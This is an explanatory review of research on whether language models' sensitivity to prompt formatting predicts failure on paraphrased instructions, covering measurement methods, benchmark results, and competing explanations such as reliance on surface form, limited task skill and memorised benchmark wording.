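# Does sensitivity to prompt formatting predict failure on reworded instructions?

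## The two failures and what it would mean for one to predict the other

Prompt sensitivity is the degree to which a language model's answers or test scores change when someone alters the prompt without changing what it asks. The alteration can be to the formatting, such as the spacing, or to the wording. Researchers have measured both effects on a large scale since 2023, mostly in separate studies. Formatting changes are easier to test, because a program can generate thousands of them and nobody has to check that the meaning survived. With rewordings, someone has to confirm that each one still asks for the same thing. If sensitivity to formatting predicted failure on reworded instructions, developers could skip much of the testing with rewordings.

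A single test question, or item, is enough to introduce both failures. Here it is in four versions.

| Version | Prompt | Right reply |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Review: The kettle broke within a week. Is this review positive or negative? Label: | negative |
| Reformatted | REVIEW:: The kettle broke within a week. Is this review positive or negative? ; LABEL:: | negative |
| Paraphrased | Review: The kettle broke within a week. Decide whether the writer's opinion is positive or negative. Label: | negative |
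| With an output instruction | Review: The kettle broke within a week. Is this review positive or negative? Write your entire reply in capital letters. Label: | NEGATIVE |

The reformatted version differs from the original by a formatting edit, which changes only the layout (casing, separators, spacing or line breaks). A model shows the formatting failure if, for example, it replies "negative" to the original and "positive" to the reformatted version. The edit doesn't change what is being asked, so at least one of the replies depended on something other than the request.

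A paraphrase changes the wording of a prompt but keeps the request and the correct answer the same. A model fails on a reworded instruction when it gets the original right and the paraphrase wrong. This can also happen with requirements about the form of the reply. For example, a model might write "NEGATIVE" when the prompt asks for capital letters, but "Negative" when the prompt says to use no lower-case letters. The output instruction in the last row of the table adds to the original, so it isn't a paraphrase. It is included because tests of instruction following mostly use requirements of this kind. Formatting edits and paraphrases are both perturbations, which are changes a tester makes to a prompt to see what happens.

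### How researchers came to measure each failure

*Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) introduced FormatSpread, a tool that samples prompt layouts and estimates how much a model's accuracy varies among them. It represents a layout as a row of fields, each with a descriptor such as "Passage", a separator such as a colon, and a slot for the text. Another string joins each field to the next. The tool chooses from lists of several separators and joining strings, a few casings, and numbering styles from digits to Roman numerals. Two layouts count as equivalent only if they share the same structure and descriptors, so the wording stays fixed. When the answer options change from A and B to I and II, the tool changes the instruction to match.

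The measure is the accuracy of the best layout minus the accuracy of the worst. Sclar and colleagues call this the spread; this report uses the term "range". Testing 320 layouts on every item in a task of 1,000 items would take 320,000 model runs. FormatSpread instead keeps a running estimate of each layout's accuracy, expressed as a probability distribution. It draws a random number from each distribution, tests the layout with the highest draw on a small batch of items, updates that layout's estimate, and repeats. Half the runs go to finding the best layout and half to finding the worst. With 320 layouts, Sclar and colleagues used 40,000 runs per task, an eighth of the number needed to test every layout on every item.

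In their main experiment, which was smaller, they drew ten layouts at random for each of 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks and kept the worked examples in the prompt constant. The largest accuracy gap between layouts was 76 points, on LLaMA-2-13B. The median gap across models and settings was 7.5 points, which is a better guide to what a user would have seen. Accuracy also varied with layout in larger models. LLaMA-2-70B had a maximum gap of 87.6 points and a median of 17.1, and GPT-3.5 had a maximum of 56.2 and a median of 6.4. But those figures come from 320 layouts, and the gap can only grow as layouts are added, so they do not show that the 70B model was more sensitive than the 13B model.

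In one example, the task was to identify the type of stereotype in a passage. Removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4.3 to 82.6 percent when the model's answer was taken to be the valid option it rated most probable. When the answer was instead read from the text the model wrote, Sclar and colleagues report that removing the colons lowered accuracy from 61.2 to 33.2 percent. So which layout is better can depend on how the answer is scored, and it can also depend on the model. If one layout beat another on LLaMA-2-7B, it also beat it on LLaMA-2-13B only 57 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance.

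The corresponding study of wording, *State of What Art?* (Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024), kept the test questions fixed and varied the instruction above them. For 25 tasks, GPT-3.5-Turbo generated more than 200 rewordings per task. An annotator read them all and removed the bad ones, roughly one in ten for one benchmark and one in six for the other. Another 14 tasks used paraphrases that other researchers had written by hand. The study tested 16 open models and, in a smaller trial, four from OpenAI, for a total of 20 models and 39 tasks. It included more than 6.5 million individual model runs.

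Their main interest was in rankings. If every wording ranked the models in the same order, it would hardly matter which one a benchmark used. To measure agreement they computed Kendall's W for each task. With m wordings ranking n models, and Rᵢ the sum of the ranks that model i receives,

W = 12 Σ(Rᵢ − R̄)² / (m²(n³ − n)),

where R̄ is the average of the Rᵢ. W equals 1 when all wordings agree on the order and approaches 0 as agreement disappears. On ten simple word tasks, such as writing a word without a given letter, W ran from 0.27 to 0.54. It was higher, 0.63 to 0.87, on 15 harder reasoning tasks. There the prompts included an example of the expected answer format and the smallest models did not take part, and either may explain some of the difference. On one of those harder tasks a model called T0pp ranked first under one wording and ninth under another.

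Changing a single word could have this effect. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" lowered Flan-T5-large's score by 28 points on average and raised the score of Flan-T5-XL, a bigger model of the same family, by 46. Some of the supposed rewordings barely changed the wording. When the older OpenAI model text-davinci-002 had to choose which of two words rhymes with a third, changing a comma to a colon raised its score from 8 percent to 85 percent. By the definitions above, that is a formatting edit, but the collection includes it as a paraphrase. Mizrahi and colleagues noticed this overlap, and anyone comparing the two failures has to separate formatting edits from rewordings more carefully than this collection does.

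These models date from 2023 or earlier and newer ones have replaced them, so the size of these gaps is weak evidence about current systems. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) compared prompts written in plain form, as prose, and as a table, each with 40 or 80 instructions. Four of the five models stayed within about 2.5 points of their plain-form score. The fifth, Gemini Flash, lost 18.1 points in one comparison, often because its visible reply contained a fragment of internal rule-checking instead of the essay. Large format effects still occur, but they may now be a problem with particular models rather than a general one.

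Comparing the two founding studies cannot answer the question either. They have only two models in common, Falcon-7B-Instruct and GPT-3.5-Turbo, which is too few to establish a correlation, and they used different tasks.

### How a program scores an instruction

Mizrahi and colleagues counted a failure when the model got the task wrong. Researchers studying instruction following more often check whether the reply has the form the user asked for. Much of that is hard to judge because people disagree about, for example, whether a text has a "funny tone". *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) avoids this problem by using only requirements that a simple program can check. Its benchmark, IFEval, has 541 prompts and 25 types of requirement, including a minimum word count, a forbidden keyword, an exact number of bullet points, a reply in valid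 JSON (a data format), and a reply without commas.

Writing the whole reply in capital letters is one of IFEval's 25 instruction types, so the last row of the kettle table can serve as an example. The checker rejects any reply that contains lower-case letters, so "NEGATIVE" passes and "Negative" fails. "POSITIVE" is the wrong answer but also passes, because IFEval checks only whether the reply follows the instruction, not whether its content is right. A model can therefore do well on IFEval and badly on Mizrahi and colleagues' tasks, or the other way round, so "fails on reworded instructions" means something different for each.

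A program can give the wrong result even when a requirement is checkable. Suppose a user wants an email to end with a fixed postscript and the model puts that postscript in bold. The formatting marks break an exact text match, so the program reports a failure where most readers would see a success. Zhou and colleagues therefore give two scores. The strict score tests the reply as it stands. The loose score tests eight versions of it, with every combination of removing the emphasis marks, the first line and the last line, and passes the reply if any version passes. This allows an opening such as "Sure, here it is", but it can also pass a real violation, for instance when cutting a line brings an overlong reply under its word limit. The paper also reports results both by requirement and by prompt, where a prompt counts as satisfied only if the reply meets every requirement in it. In late 2023,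 GPT-4 met 83.6 percent of requirements and fully satisfied 76.9 percent of prompts on the strict score.

Zhou and colleagues worried that a tester could not distinguish skill at following an instruction from skill at following one phrasing of it, so they rephrased their prompts to vary the language across the benchmark. But each prompt still appears in only one wording, so one cannot tell from a high score whether the model would have met the same requirement in other words. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) uses families of closely related prompts to try to fill this gap. Here, instruction-following reliability means how consistently a model meets the stated requirements across the prompts in such a family.

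### Flips, drops and ranges

Accuracy can conceal most of what happens when a prompt changes. The table below holds invented answers from one model to six multiple-choice items.

| Item | Correct answer | Original | Reformatted | Paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | A | A |
| 2 | B | B | C | B |
| 3 | C | C | A | D |
| 4 | D | A | D | A |
| 5 | A | B | A | C |
| 6 | B | D | D | D |
| Number correct | | 3 | 3 | 2 |

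The accuracy drop is accuracy on the original prompts minus accuracy on the altered ones. A flip is a change of answer between two versions of an item. Under reformatting, the model flipped on items 2, 3, 4 and 5, a flip rate of four in six, but the accuracy drop is zero because two answers went from right to wrong and two from wrong to right. Paraphrasing caused only two flips but lowered accuracy by one in six, or about 17 points. Which perturbation did more harm therefore depends on the measure. The paraphrasing flip on item 5 did not affect accuracy, because the model replaced one wrong answer with another.

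Over the three versions the range is also 17 points, from three correct to two. Consistency is the degree to which a model gives the same answer to every version of an item, right or wrong. Only items 1 and 6 qualify, and the model is wrong about item 6 every time. (Usage varies. Errica, Sanvito and colleagues (2025), in *What Did I Do Wrong?*, use "sensitivity" for changes of prediction across rephrasings, which needs no correct answers to compute, and "consistency" for how predictions vary among items of the same class.)

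Accuracy sets limits on flipping. Let a and b be a model's accuracy on two versions of a test in which every item has one right answer, and let f be the share of items that flip. Accuracy can't change by more than the share of items that flip, so f is at least |a − b|. An item can flip only if the model gets it wrong in at least one version, so f is at most (1 − a) + (1 − b). If accuracy is 50 percent on both versions, every answer could change, but at 95 percent no more than a tenth could. A more accurate model will thus tend to look steadier from arithmetic alone, which makes raw flip rates a poor way to compare a strong model with a weak one. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026), a study of multiple-choice tests, makes the same point about the upper limit. It also found that the flip rate still tracked accuracy on items that were not used to compute the flip rate, so arithmetic may not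 fully explain the link.

Cancelling flips are common in practice. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, found them in models compressed to use fewer computing resources, where overall accuracy barely moved while individual answers changed in both directions. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026), two compression methods left accuracies of 74.28 and 73.70 percent, a difference of 0.58 points, yet 17.66 percent of the items changed between right and wrong. In both papers, the model changed while the prompt stayed the same. *Stability-Aware Prompt Optimization for Clinical Data Abstraction* (2026) reports a parallel result for changes in wording. With Llama 3 70B on a medical records task, candidate prompts of similar accuracy had very different flip rates over three paraphrases.

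A range also depends only on the two extremes, so it widens as the tester adds versions. Sclar and colleagues estimated that going from 10 to 20 layouts would add at least five points to the range on about 17 percent of tasks. Comparing a range over ten formatting edits with a range over two hundred paraphrases would therefore be misleading, even for the same model on the same items. Flip rates are instead inflated by rerun noise, the changes that appear when the identical prompt is run twice.

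### Three readings of "predicts"

The claim that formatting sensitivity predicts failure on reworded instructions can be about models, tasks or individual items, and a study can support one version while leaving the others open. Across models, it means that the models whose answers change most under reformatting also fail most on reworded instructions, which would matter to someone choosing which model to buy. Across tasks, it means that a given model is fragile in both ways on the same kinds of work, so a quick formatting test would show a developer where to spend money on paraphrases. The version about items is the most demanding. It means that if a model's answer to a particular request changes under reformatting, the model is likely to fail that request when it is reworded. A live system could use this by sending each request in two layouts and treating disagreement as a warning.

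Four invented models, each facing the same ten items, show how the readings come apart.

| Model | Items that flip under reformatting | Items the model fails when reworded |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 |
| B | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 5, 6, 7, 8 |
| C | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2 |
| D | 1, 2 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |

B flips more than A and fails more, so the claim holds across these two models. It doesn't hold across items, because no item both flips and fails in either model, and a warning system based on flips would have missed every failure. For C and D, the claim holds across items but not across models. All of C's failures are on items that flip, and both of D's flips are on items it fails. But C flips twice as often as D and fails half as often, so a buyer who used the formatting test to choose between them would choose D, which fails more. The claim can also hold across tasks without holding across items. If items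 1 to 8 are arithmetic and items 9 and 10 are spelling, B both flips and fails on arithmetic and does neither on spelling, even though the four items that flip are not among those it fails when reworded.

There is some reason to expect that sensitivity to formatting on a given item will not reliably predict failure when that item is reworded. In the master's thesis *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, Sadrieh (2026) trained and tested four models on many phrasings of the same tasks. On average, 54 percent of the variability on individual items came from the interaction between phrasing and item. Few phrasings were consistently best or worst; a given phrasing suited some items and not others. If fragility depends largely on the combination of item and wording, then a changed answer after one edit may reveal little about the effect of another edit, especially one of a different type. The thesis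 varied phrasing but not layout, so this is only an expectation.

A correlation at any level would also leave open why it exists, and there are four main views.

One view is that both failures come from reliance on surface form. The model responds to a prompt's layout and exact wording as well as its meaning, so changing either can change the answer. A second view attributes both failures to limited skill at the task. A model that barely knows an answer will be easily swayed by any change to the prompt, so the correlation should shrink once accuracy is held equal. A third view is that layout and wording expose separate weaknesses, so a model might overcome one and keep the other. The last view is that much of the apparent sensitivity comes from the scorer. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) lends this some support, finding that accuracy differences between prompt formats depended largely on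 whether a program could parse the reply.

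## The view that both failures come from reliance on surface form

A language model receives layout and wording together as one sequence of tokens (words, word fragments and symbols) and computes the probability of each possible next token from the whole sequence. A capital letter, an extra colon and a synonym all change that sequence, and nothing marks the colon as formatting and the synonym as content. If a model treats them differently, it learned to do so in training. On the surface-form view, the model has learned this distinction incompletely and has also learned to associate answers with the look and wording of text. If so, training on varied layouts should also help the model handle rewordings.

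*Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) puts part of this argument into mathematics. Let h₀ be the model's internal representation of a prompt (a long list of numbers), h₁ its representation of another prompt with the same meaning, and π(y | h) the probability it gives to the answer y. When h₀ and h₁ are close,

log π(y | h₁) − log π(y | h₀) ≈ ∇log π(y | h₀) · (h₁ − h₀).

The gradient, ∇log π, measures how steeply the log probability changes as each number in the representation changes. The difference h₁ − h₀ includes differences in style as well as meaning. To this approximation, a change in style leaves the probability the same only if it doesn't change the representation, or changes it in a direction perpendicular to the gradient. The formula holds for any smooth function, so it explains how a change in style can affect the answer but not how often it does.

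### Measuring sensitivity through interactions

Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, looked for changes that the final answer can hide. They start from a score, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability the model gives to the correct answer, and split it into contributions from groups of words. To do this they replace words with a placeholder and record the score for every combination of hidden and visible words. An interaction is what a group of words adds to the score when all of them are visible, over and above what its smaller subgroups add. For a group S,

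I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |S′|) v(S′), summed over every subgroup S′ of S,

where v(S′) is the score with only the words in S′ visible and |S| is the number of words in S. Their example is "He is a green hand", where "green hand" means a beginner. The scores below are invented.

| Visible words | Score | Interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | −2.0 | (baseline) |
| "green" | −1.8 | 0.2 |
| "hand" | −1.7 | 0.3 |
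| "green" and "hand" | 1.0 | 2.5 |

The last interaction is 1.0 − (−1.8) − (−1.7) + (−2.0) = 2.5. Each word alone has little effect, and nearly all of the change in score comes from the pair. The baseline and the three interactions add up to the full score of 1.0.

The order of an interaction is the number of words in it. Low-order interactions involve up to a third of the words in the question and its answer options, and high-order ones involve more than two thirds. One test question, which asks which of four animals does not lay eggs, has 13 words including the options, so its low-order interactions involve four words or fewer. Computing its interactions requires 2¹³, or 8,192, masked versions of the question. Qin and colleagues also count interactions that take effect when any one word of a group is visible, which brings the total to 16,384 interactions. They keep only those larger than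 about a tenth of the largest, because most are close to zero.

They then change the template around the question. In their example, writing "ANSWERS" and "ANSWER" in capitals moves the model's choice from dogs, which is right, to chickens. The interaction between "lay" and "eggs" hardly changes, from 0.62 to 0.61, but the one among "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" goes from 0.52 to −0.06. For each interaction that is large under either template, with values I and Î, the measure is

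|I − Î| / ((|I| + |Î|) / 2),

averaged over interactions, pairs of templates and questions. It runs from 0 for no change to 2 for any change of sign, so the two interactions above count about 0.03 and 2. An effect that vanishes under one template also counts 2, even if it only just cleared the threshold under the other, which pushes the averages up.

Qin and colleagues applied the measure to 50 open models on two multiple-choice benchmarks, ARC (school science) and MMLU (school, university and professional subjects). Scores ranged from 1.27 for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to 1.75 for Mistral-7B-v0.3, and models with higher scores also gave less consistent answers. When the answer changed between templates, about half of the large interactions reversed sign. Even when the answer stayed the same, most large interactions reversed sign or changed in size by more than a factor of two. This is good evidence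 for the surface-form view, because only the template around the question differed.

Four factors were associated with lower sensitivity. One was fine-tuning on instructions or dialogue, which lowered Llama-3-8B's score from 1.66 to 1.47 but did not improve OLMoE-7B's. Another was scale, with scores in the Qwen2.5 instruction-tuned series falling from 1.68 at 0.5 billion parameters to 1.27 at 72 billion. Dense models, which use all their parameters on every token, were generally less sensitive than mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many sub-networks. Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a dense model, scored 1.48, against 1.58 for a mixture-of-experts model of the same generation that uses 3 billion parameters per token. Finally, worked examples in the prompt lowered sensitivity, and for most models the first example brought the largest drop. Those examples used the same layout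 as the question that followed, so they showed the model the layout as well as the task.

All four factors mainly affected low-order interactions, which were already the most stable. High-order interactions stayed unstable. Qin and colleagues treat this as a common mechanism, but the decomposition is weaker evidence about a model's inner workings than that suggests. Interactions defined this way add up exactly to the output of any function, so the exact match does not show that the network computes with these groups of words. Some of the high-order instability may also come from arithmetic, because an interaction among ten words combines 1,024 scores, and small shifts in each can add up to a large one. A separate method, *ProxySPEX*, gives some independent reason to focus on small groups, since it found that high-order interactions in language models often come with interactions among subsets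 of the same words.

Qin and colleagues' main experiments used five templates that differed only in formatting (casing, single or double colons, and "A." versus "A)"). They also tested the mechanism on paraphrased or reordered instructions from Dolly-15k, a collection of open-ended requests. For example, "characters from The X-Files who are bald or balding" became "figures from The X-Files that are losing their hair or bald". The same four factors lowered sensitivity in this test, again mostly through low-order interactions.

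So the finding does extend to paraphrase on one dataset, though the paper gives less detail about this test. The formula compares the same group of words under two prompts, but a paraphrase replaces some of those words. The appendix on this test explains how to choose the words but not how to pair old ones with new ones, and it does not list the models. Qin and colleagues also do not report whether the models most sensitive to templates were the most sensitive to paraphrase. Models differed even in which formatting edits affected them more. Nine of ten dense models reacted more to doubled colons than to capitals, while five of six mixture-of-experts models showed the opposite. These differences were small, all below 0.1, but they do not suggest that a single trait governs every response to surface form.

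### Internal representations of truth

If models' knowledge depends on familiar text, the effect should be visible in their internal activations before they answer any question. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, tested this with probes, small classifiers that use those activations to distinguish true statements from false ones. They used ten models from four families and statements from four datasets, and altered the statements with typing errors, stray punctuation, negation, inverted "Yoda" word order, and translation into French and Spanish. They trained and tested the probes on the altered text, so a probe's failure can't be explained by its having seen only clean text.

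They measured how unfamiliar a statement was by its perplexity, exp(−(1/N) Σ log P(uᵢ | earlier tokens)), which is high when the model gives low probability to the statement's N tokens uᵢ. For one model family with public training data, they compared perplexity with how often the statements' word sequences occurred in that data. The correlation was −0.69, so perplexity is a fair but imperfect stand-in for unfamiliarity.

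On simple true-or-false statements, the probes for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct began with an AUC of at least 0.96. AUC is the chance that a probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one, so guessing gives 0.5. AUC fell as perplexity rose, with a slope of about −0.45 for the two probes that read activations and −0.64 for a method that reads the model's own true-or-false reply. The decline was steepest on MMLU, at −1.76. The slope also varied widely between models. On the simple statements, it was −1.53 for Llama 3.1 70B and only −0.07 for Gemma-3 4B.

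Haller and colleagues repeated the MMLU analysis on questions that the model had answered correctly. AUC was higher on these questions, but it fell at least as fast as it did on the full set. On one probe, the slope was −0.67, compared with −0.53 for all questions. This counts against the idea that models are fragile only where they lack knowledge, since a correct answer to the standard wording did not mean that the model's representation would be robust to rewording.

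Unfamiliarity, as measured by perplexity, doesn't explain everything, however. Translation did not measurably raise perplexity, yet it did more damage than perplexity would predict. Haller and colleagues also report that topics with more familiar text were not more robust. High-school US history had low perplexity and a slope of −1.80, while electrical engineering had high perplexity and a slope of −0.20. But the electrical engineering probe started at an AUC of 0.64, against 0.81 for history, so its AUC had much less room to fall. Haller and colleagues left their smallest Llama model out of a comparison of sizes for the same reason. The history items were also about ten times as long.

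None of the alterations was an ordinary paraphrase. Haller and colleagues explain that it is hard to automatically generate paraphrases that keep the meaning and are unfamiliar enough. Stray punctuation is closer to a formatting edit, but it interrupts the sentence instead of changing the layout around it. The study therefore supports the general claim that surface form affects what a model represents, but it doesn't measure either failure directly.

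### Accuracy losses on reworded questions

Navarro Carranza (2025), in *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests*, tested the effect of paraphrasing directly. Two models of 7 billion parameters answered about 300 questions from each of ARC's two sets, Easy and Challenge. Each model reworded the questions for the other, leaving the answer options unchanged. With the reworded questions, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy fell from 90 to 84 percent on Easy and from 89 to 83 percent on Challenge. Mistral-7B-Instruct's fell from 84 to 74 percent and from 75 to 69 percent. Most of the answers whose correctness changed went from right to wrong, but a fair number went from wrong to right.

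A six-point loss is about 18 questions out of 300, and each question had only one paraphrase. Manual inspection also found paraphrases that added or dropped information, so some of the loss comes from flawed paraphrases rather than from the model.

In a larger comparison, *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) tested how 23 models responded to changes in vocabulary and grammar separately. They used MMLU, SQuAD (finding an answer in a passage) and AMEGA (free-form answers to clinical cases). In one version of each benchmark, Llama-3.3-70B replaced words with synonyms. In the other, a parser identified sentences that allowed a grammatical change, such as active to passive, and Llama-3.3-70B made the change.

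| Benchmark | Average loss with synonyms | Average loss with changed grammar |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (accuracy, points) | 7.72 | 1.64 |
| SQuAD (word overlap with the right answer, points) | 3.38 | 2.72 |
| AMEGA (guideline score out of 50) | 1.25 | 0.54 |

Kostić and colleagues conclude that models depend more on surface word patterns than on abstract grammar. This partly fits the surface-form view, since replacing words hurt performance even though the meaning was supposed to stay the same. But changing the grammar also alters the surface, and it lowered MMLU scores by less than two points. The view needs to explain why one kind of surface change hurts performance so much more than another.

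Part of the explanation may be that the synonyms sometimes changed the question's meaning. One MMLU item asks which approach expresses Abraham Maslow's idea that some motives matter more to survival than others. The reworded version changes the right answer from "Hierarchy of needs" to "Ladder of necessities". "Hierarchy of needs" is the name of a theory, and a person who knew it well might hesitate over the substitute. On SQuAD, where the synonym prompt had to leave the answer string in the passage unchanged, the gap between synonym and grammar rewordings was much smaller. Altered technical terms can't explain Navarro Carranza's losses in the same way, because the answer options there were not reworded.

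Kostić and colleagues also report that larger models lost more accuracy on MMLU when synonyms replaced the original words, with a correlation of 0.84 between size and loss. This is partly a floor effect. Llama-3.2-1B started at 25.7 percent on four-option questions, where guessing gives 25 percent, so it had little accuracy to lose. Qwen3-235B lost 16 percent of its accuracy above chance, while the much smaller Qwen3-4B lost 24 percent. Among the 20 models that scored above 50 percent, all but one lost between 7 and 10.2 points. With so little variation between models, a formatting test would have little to predict on this benchmark.

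### Memorised benchmark wording as a rival explanation

ARC, MMLU and SQuAD have been public for years, and copies of their questions may be in the models' training data. A model that has seen a question with its answer can recall the answer from the exact wording, which a paraphrase removes. Accuracy then falls even if the model handles rewording well on questions it has never seen. Navarro Carranza raises this possibility but did not check the training data for copies.

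Memorising a question is one way of relying on surface form, so the two explanations overlap, but they predict different results. If a model does worse on reworded questions because it memorised the originals, it should do better on the original wording than on any alternative, and the problem would disappear on requests that a user has just written. A general dependence on wording would still affect those requests, and the model should do better on some rewordings than on the original and worse on others.

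The evidence suggests that memorisation explains some of the failures on reworded questions, but not all of them. In Navarro Carranza's test, rewording changed more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. Memorisation would produce that excess, but so would clumsy paraphrases. The changes from wrong to right are harder to explain by memorisation, as is the finding by Mizrahi and colleagues that replacing "excludes" with "lacks" hurt one model and helped a larger model of the same family. The drop in MMLU scores when words were replaced with synonyms is consistent with memorisation, especially where the answer options were also reworded, but no experiment cited here compares published questions with new ones.

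Memorised wording also explains formatting failures poorly, because a formatting edit doesn't change the words. It could explain them only if the model had memorised the layout too. If memorisation causes much of the drop in performance on paraphrased instructions and something else causes the formatting failures, sensitivity to formatting would be a poor guide to how a model handles rewording.

### Why a shared mechanism need not give a useful prediction

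If the surface-form view is right about the mechanism, the approximation from *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* gives a reason to expect the two failures on the same items. A formatting edit and a paraphrase of one prompt start from the same representation, so they share a gradient. Where that gradient is steep, both are more likely to change the answer. But each effect also depends on the direction in which the representation moves. If formatting edits and paraphrases move it in unrelated directions, one can raise the probability of the right answer while the other lowers it or does nothing.

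The distance a representation moves is also a poor guide in practice. Qin and colleagues compared 15 base models with their fine-tuned versions, measuring how similar each model's final internal states were under different templates. The base model's states were more similar in 8 of the 15 pairs, even though fine-tuning nearly always lowered the interaction-based score.

A correlation across models could also come from differences in skill. Larger and fine-tuned models tend to be both more accurate and more consistent, and Qin and colleagues did not compare models of equal accuracy. A pool of small base models and large tuned ones could therefore show a strong correlation between sensitivity to formatting and sensitivity to rewording, even if neither predicted the other among the large tuned models a developer would choose between.

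## The view that both failures reflect limited skill at the task

Differences in skill might explain both failures, as well as a correlation across models, if a model changes its answer after a change of layout or wording only on tasks it hasn't mastered. In *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) argue that consistency comes with mastery of a particular task and is only weakly a trait of the model. They expect models to become consistent on new tasks as they get good at them, and suggest that researchers put less effort into measuring and improving consistency separately.

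### Accuracy and consistency on six benchmarks

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues tested nine open models on six classification benchmarks. The easiest were IMDB (whether a film review is positive or negative) and BoolQ (yes-or-no questions), and the hardest was GPQA (graduate-level science). They ran 100 items from each benchmark in 24 versions each. The versions combined two wordings of the prompt template, two or four worked examples, two temperatures (how random the model's choice of words is) and three noise conditions. The noise conditions were no noise, spaces replaced with another character such as a tab, and a random string added at each end of the prompt. An item counted as consistent only if all 24 replies matched.

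Across the resulting 54 model-benchmark pairs, accuracy explained 92.4 percent of the variance in consistency. The slope was 1.05, so one more point of accuracy went with about one more point of consistency. On IMDB, where every model scored between 95 and 97 percent, 81 to 94 percent of items were consistent.

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues found the same pattern in *The Mighty ToRR* (2025), an earlier benchmark by several of the same researchers. It tests reasoning about tables and presents the same table in different formats, such as markdown or comma-separated text. Its robustness score is one minus the average gap between a model's best and worst score on an item. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues take the match as evidence that their finding doesn't depend on their choice of tasks or measure of consistency.

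Neither result compares formatting with rewording directly. ToRR's example prompts keep the instructions identical and change the table. The 24-version test includes both kinds of edit, but its only layout change is the replaced spaces, and its only rewording is one alternative template per benchmark. Its consistency score pools all the versions.

### The chance baseline

A model that is nearly always right will nearly always give consistent answers, so Ashury-Tahan and colleagues compared their results with chance. If a model gets each of 24 versions right with probability 0.96, independently of the others, it gets all 24 right with probability 0.96²⁴, or about 38 percent. They observed 81 to 94 percent on IMDB and conclude that high accuracy alone does not explain these higher figures.

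But the baseline assumes that every item is equally hard. A hypothetical model might always get 90 of 100 items right and have a 60 percent chance of getting each version of the other ten right. Its accuracy would be 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.60, or 96 percent. The probability of getting all 24 versions of a hard item right is 0.6²⁴, about five in a million, so the model would be consistent on the 90 easy items and almost never on the rest. Its consistency would be about 90 percent, well above the baseline and within the range observed on IMDB, even though its answers to the ten hard items vary at random. A model that got 96 items right every time and gave the same wrong answer every time on the other four would have the same accuracy and perfect consistency.

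This holds generally. If pᵢ is the probability of a right answer on item i, then

average of pᵢ²⁴ ≥ (average of pᵢ)²⁴,

and the two sides are equal only when all the pᵢ are the same. Any variation in difficulty therefore lifts a model above the baseline. Beating it shows that errors cluster on particular items. This fits the skill view, but it doesn't show that the model resists changes to the prompt any better than it resists being run again. A more informative baseline would run one unchanged prompt 24 times, especially as both temperatures in the study leave room for rerun noise.

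### Whether consistency belongs to the task or the model

Based on the accuracies in the paper, about 87 percent of the variation in accuracy among the regression's 54 points is between benchmarks, and the rest is between models on the same benchmark. Average accuracy was 97 percent on IMDB, for example, and 45 percent on GPQA. The regression is good evidence that models are more consistent on easy tasks than on hard ones, but it is less useful to a buyer choosing among models that do one task about equally well.

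The paper contains a counterexample on that narrower question. OpenAI's open models gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b differed by one point of accuracy on BoolQ, but the larger model was consistent on 78 percent of items and the smaller on 56 percent. The regression slope would predict a difference in consistency of about one point, and sampling error would rarely produce a 22-point gap with 100 items. On MMLU, a six-point difference in accuracy came with a 40 percent difference in consistency. Llama-4-Scout was six points less accurate than gpt-oss-20b on BoolQ, but its consistency was 70.4 points above its chance baseline, or about 75 percent. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues acknowledge the gpt-oss result and consider such differences modest compared with the overall trend.

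The correlation between performance and robustness in the ToRR scores similarly depends on the range of models included. On WikiTableQuestions, one of ToRR's ten datasets, the correlation is 0.98 across 14 models. It falls to 0.73 when three much weaker models are excluded, leaving the 11 that scored 0.80 or higher.

In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of rewording alone. They gave 13 models paraphrased questions that had passed two automatic checks for preserved meaning, and turned off random sampling. In the table, a question has mixed results if a model's answers to its different wordings did not all receive the same grade.

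| Benchmark | Models | Accuracy on original wording (%) | Questions with mixed results (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-Mini, GPT-4o, Qwen3-14B, Qwen3-32B | 94.0–94.9 | 15.1–17.2 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-Mini, Qwen3-14B | 94.4–95.9 | 6.3–7.7 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.4–0.9 | 4.2–5.0 |
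| SimpleQA | Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-4B | 1.1–1.7 | 43.1–47.2 |

In the GSM8K row, five models from two companies have nearly the same accuracy and nearly the same rate of mixed results, as the skill view predicts. But on MATH-500, accuracy is similar and the rate is about half as high. That difference may not mean much, because the MATH-500 sample had only 152 questions and the number of paraphrases that passed the checks could differ between benchmarks.

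The SimpleQA rows are a bigger problem for this view. All four models answered almost no questions correctly, yet two were consistent and two were not. SimpleQA replies can be correct, incorrect or not attempted. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B were consistent because they nearly always declined to answer. In a separate run on some of the same questions, they made no attempt at 95 and 97 percent of them, respectively. The two Qwen3 models were so rarely right that they must mostly have alternated between declining and giving a wrong answer. Accuracy doesn't capture this difference in how models respond when they can't answer correctly.

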